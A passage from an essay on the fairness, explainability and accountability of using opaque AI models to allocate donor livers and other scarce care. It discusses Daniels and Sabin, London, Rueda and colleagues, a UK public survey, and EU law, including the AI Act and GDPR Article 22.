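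With an opaque predictive model, an institution can publish the prediction target, the list of inputs and the results of accuracy tests, but it can't say how much each input contributed to a particular patient's score. Still, the target alone may fail the relevance condition. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* includes a case study of an American algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. Fair-minded people would accept need as a reason for extra care, but not past spending. A patient could have objected on those grounds without understanding anything else about the model.

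A language model can answer every refused patient in plain words and respond to objections, which no formula can do, but its stated reasons may have little to do with its choice. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), writing about their study *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, said they had tried ChatGPT on liver allocation and found its responses inconsistent and at times contradictory. An appeal might succeed merely because somebody asked again, which would give people who complain an extra chance, of unknown size, that other patients don't get. A hospital could do better by fixing the version of the model, keeping every prompt and answer, and testing whether irrelevant changes alter the result, but the model would have to pass those tests before it was used.

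### When a fair procedure refuses the wrong person

A committee could publish its reasons, hear appeals and submit to inspection, and still decide that blind patients should rank below sighted ones because their years of life count for less. A blind patient who died as a result would have suffered an injustice even though the committee followed the procedure, at least if Harris is right about quality of life.

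Daniels and Sabin anticipated this and said that more general requirements of justice, such as not discriminating, also constrain decisions. The American philosopher Leonard Fleck takes a similar position. According to a review of his book *Just Caring* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that democratic deliberation about rationing has to respect principles such as fair equality of opportunity, although those principles can't tell people exactly how to ration.

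Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, asks whether the four conditions make decisions fair as well as legitimate, and concludes that the answer is "not a clear yes". Rawls had distinguished several ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In a criminal trial, the correct result is to convict only the guilty, and the procedure sometimes fails to reach it. In a fair bet, no result is correct beforehand, so whatever the procedure produces is fair. Rid thinks accountability for reasonableness is best understood as a constrained version of the second kind, in which justice rules out some results and a fair process makes any of the remaining results fair.

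This describes the choice between A and B well. The priority view leaves open how strong the priority should be, so a committee that settles it by a fair process treats neither of them unjustly. It works less well for the blind patient, because people also disagree about where the limits are. A utilitarian may regard lower priority for blindness as a permissible way to maximise health, while Harris regards it as discrimination. That dispute is about what the procedure may do, so Daniels and Sabin can't leave it to the procedure. Somebody has to defend the limits on their merits, as legislatures and courts do when they write and apply discrimination law.

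The right to have a decision revised also has less value when the decision is fatal. An insurer that wrongly refuses a drug can often pay for it later. A donated heart lasts only a few hours, so nobody can appeal against a particular offer, and correcting the rule next year won't help C. So people on a waiting list need the chance to check their data and challenge their ranking before an organ arrives.

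### London and Rueda on explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should matter more than explanation in medical AI. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors have long used aspirin and lithium without fully knowing how they work, because experience showed that they worked. London argues that it is therefore inconsistent to forbid doctors an accurate model because nobody can explain it. He adds that demanding explanations may even harm patients, since some of the most accurate models are also the hardest to understand. He does insist on careful tests of accuracy.

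Rueda and colleagues accept that this matters a great deal if justice is about results. But they think procedures matter too, particularly when treating one patient means refusing another. Their example is a neural network that predicts how patients will do after a liver transplant. Its designers can leave out ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, but a combination of clinical facts may carry the same information, and nobody can measure how much it affects the result. A patient who dies after being ranked lower could have been denied the liver because of a factor that should not have counted, such as ethnicity.

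A patient ranked below the cut-off for a liver bears a loss for somebody else's benefit and has no choice about it. It seems reasonable to owe that person more of a justification than a patient who takes lithium, a poorly understood drug, for their own benefit and can refuse it.

Rueda and colleagues object most strongly to opaque models when someone will go without the resource. But if three livers are available for three compatible patients, the model affects only who gets which liver, so accuracy may matter more than explanation. The same is true when a model decides who gets an intensive-care bed first and everyone will get one soon. Rueda and colleagues add that accuracy and explanation do not always conflict, and some systems have achieved satisfactory levels of both. An institution should try a simple method, such as the decision tree that matched the fine-tuned language models, before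 claiming it must sacrifice explanation.

### A model that saves lives but can't be explained

Suppose 1,000 people are waiting for a liver, and 200 of them belong to a minority. The hospital can use either a published score or a more accurate but opaque model.

| | Deaths with the published score | Deaths with the opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (800 people) | 80 (10%) | 48 (6%) |
| Minority (200 people) | 20 (10%) | 32 (16%) |
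| Everyone | 100 | 80 |

The totals favour London. If the hospital keeps the published score so that it can give everyone an explanation, 20 more people will die, and an explanation won't help them. People choosing a policy without knowing who they would be, as in the lifeboat example, would accept some unexplained decisions in return for a lower risk of death.

The middle row supports Rueda and colleagues, because the model saves lives overall while raising the minority's risk by more than half. But the hospital could discover this by comparing death rates, without understanding how the model works, much as simulations revealed the UK liver score's error about cancer. Testing can therefore achieve much of what people expect from explanation. It won't protect a group that nobody thinks to check, such as people with a rare disease, whereas an explanation might show that the model was handling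 their cases strangely.

Even if the model tests well, a refused patient still has no reason for the refusal. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) separates an algorithm's mathematical legitimacy, which is its accuracy at a given task, from its social legitimacy, which depends on the rationale for using that task to decide who gets an opportunity. The hospital can give that rationale even when it can't explain the model. Rueda and colleagues say patients should be able to learn why the institution adopted the system, what precautions it took against bias and which ethical criteria guided the allocation.

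The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. London is mostly defending an opaque forecast, and Rueda and colleagues allow one in some circumstances, provided that people can justify the decision based on it. An institution that ranks patients by predicted benefit could tell C that B was expected to gain more years, how accurate such forecasts have been, and how to correct a mistake in C's records. It would still owe C an admission that it can't say exactly why the model made that forecast. This gap in the explanation seems acceptable if the opaque model saves many more lives than an explainable score would and doesn't harm any group that the institution can identify. If it saves only one extra life in a thousand, the explainable score seems better.

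### A committee that hides its reasons

Suppose a committee refuses a patient because its members are annoyed about missed appointments, but its letter says the prognosis was too poor. The letter is clear and gives a relevant reason, so it appears to meet the first two conditions. The patient appeals with new evidence about prognosis and loses again, because the refusal was never based on prognosis. If the committee had given no reason, the patient might at least have asked about the appointments.

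Doctors have disguised their worries about prognosis, and procurement staff have routinely recorded "time constraints" instead of their real reasons. Committee members may also believe a false explanation of their own choice. London can fairly say that critics who reject opaque models should be just as suspicious of people.

Rueda and colleagues' argument still holds, but it applies to human allocators as well. A refused patient is owed the actual reason for the refusal, and a plausible letter doesn't prove that the reason it gives is the actual one. An auditor could compare patients with similar prognoses to see whether the committee more often refused those who had missed appointments, or send the committee two files that differ only in attendance. Researchers use the same tests on opaque models. A published point score has an advantage here because the stated reasons and the calculation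 are the same, as long as staff follow it.

### What the public accepts

The public seems to care less about explanation than many ethicists do. Rueda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anne-Marie Nussberger and others in which people valued both accuracy and understandable AI but tended to choose accuracy when the stakes were high and they could not have both. In two citizens' juries, most jurors preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, although they valued explanation more in other settings, such as criminal justice.

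Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked about livers. They surveyed 200 UK adults online in 2022 and excluded 28 who failed attention checks, leaving 172.

| Response | Share of the 172 |
|---|---|
| AI is acceptable in medicine | 84.3% |
| AI is acceptable in liver allocation | 69.2% |
| AI would be more consistent than humans | 89% |
| AI would be less biased than humans | 82.0% |
| AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of a case | 73.3% |
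| AI would lead to the dehumanisation of healthcare | 61.6% |
| A transplant committee should be able to override the AI | 87.2% |

When participants divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, accuracy received the most on average, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. When asked how to build the system, 40.7% wanted it to learn from past human decisions, 34.9% wanted people to program its objectives, and the rest were neutral. The researchers told half the participants that a committee would decide and the other half that an AI would, but this made very little difference to which facts about patients they thought should count.

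The survey offers only moderate support for machines. The researchers asked whether AI was acceptable but did not offer a human alternative, because earlier studies had found that people generally prefer humans to make medical and ethical decisions. They acknowledge that this may have made the answers more favourable to AI. The participants were also imagining a policy, and someone who had just been refused a liver might value an explanation more. The fieldwork came before ChatGPT, so views may have changed. Keswani and colleagues later found cautious interest in their American interviews, which fits the UK results fairly well.

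A practical concern is that using AI to allocate organs could discourage donation. Most of the UK participants (72.7%) said it would not make them less likely to donate, but 10.5% said it would. If that many donors withdrew, each remaining liver would have to provide about 12% more benefit to make up for the loss. Some of the 10.5% might not have donated anyway, which the researchers say a further study should check.

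### Who answers for a refusal?

Suppose a committee wrote the rule, a model scored the patient and a clinician signed the refusal. The patient dies, and the family wants to know who was responsible. The committee never saw the patient, the model's developers say they only made a forecast, and the clinician says she followed the ranking.

Who is to blame depends on what went wrong. If a nurse entered the wrong test result, the hospital is responsible for the mistake and for having no check to catch it. If the model underestimated the danger for people with cancer, the developers and the agency that approved the model should answer for that. If the forecast was right but the rule did not count anything after five years, the committee has to defend the rule. The clinician who signed may have done nothing wrong in any of these cases, unless she could reasonably have noticed the error.

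Investigators can tell these cases apart only if people kept records. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes accountability as a relationship in which a forum questions an actor and can impose consequences, such as punishment. It adopts a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues to record suitable information at every stage, starting before the system is built, when the institution should define the problem and consider whom the system will affect. It adds that the institution should also decide then whether the system needs to be explainable. This is good advice, because a hospital that first asks about explainability after a patient dies may already be using a system that nobody can explain.

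Opaque systems make blame harder to trace. Rueda and colleagues cite Kirsten Martin's warning that firms will have an incentive to make their programs more complex if complexity lets them avoid accountability. A grieving family shouldn't have to work out which of four organisations made the mistake. One remedy is for the institution that refuses the patient to answer for the whole decision, and then pursue the developer itself if the software was at fault.

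### When does a signature add anything?

Rueda and colleagues stress that a prediction is not a decision, since a person can always depart from it. That is true in principle, but a clinician who has to approve 60 refusals in a two-hour meeting has two minutes for each. If she sees only the score, she has no other information to challenge it with, and her signature mainly gives the family someone to blame.

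A reviewer can help when she knows facts the model lacks, such as a recent infection, and has the time and authority to act on them. Like the caseworker who reverses a rule's decisions, she improves the results only if more than half of her changes correct mistakes. Allocation is also difficult because moving one patient up moves another down, and a doctor who knows her own patient well and the next patient only as a number is badly placed to compare them. She may be more useful for checking facts than for changing the order.

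An institution could test whether reviewers are doing their job by giving them some files with deliberate errors, such as another patient's blood results, and counting how many they catch. Counting how often they disagree with the model won't show this, because they should rarely disagree with a good one. If they miss most of the planted errors, the 87.2% who wanted a committee to be able to override the AI would be getting much less protection than they imagined. The institution could also ask reviewers to write down their own judgment before they see the model's score.

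### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients and those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, such as healthcare. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

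Those duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including triage and public services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

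Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on one of the listed high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right will probably be of little use until the rules on high-risk systems apply. It is also unclear how far the right applies to transplantation, because the list mentions eligibility for healthcare but not the ranking of eligible patients. A simple points formula, with rules written entirely by people, falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

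EU data protection law already gives people some rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions, it requires safeguards, which in many cases include the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data. The UK has relaxed its version of the law but kept tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

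An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person sign off on an algorithm's output. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A hospital that nearly always followed a model's ranking might face the same argument. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A hospital could do that even with an opaque model, by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model.

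These rights apply only if a computer played a part in the decision. A patient refused by a committee that decided by discussion and vote alone has to rely on national law about when public bodies must give reasons, and may be entitled to a less detailed explanation than a patient whom a model ranked too low.
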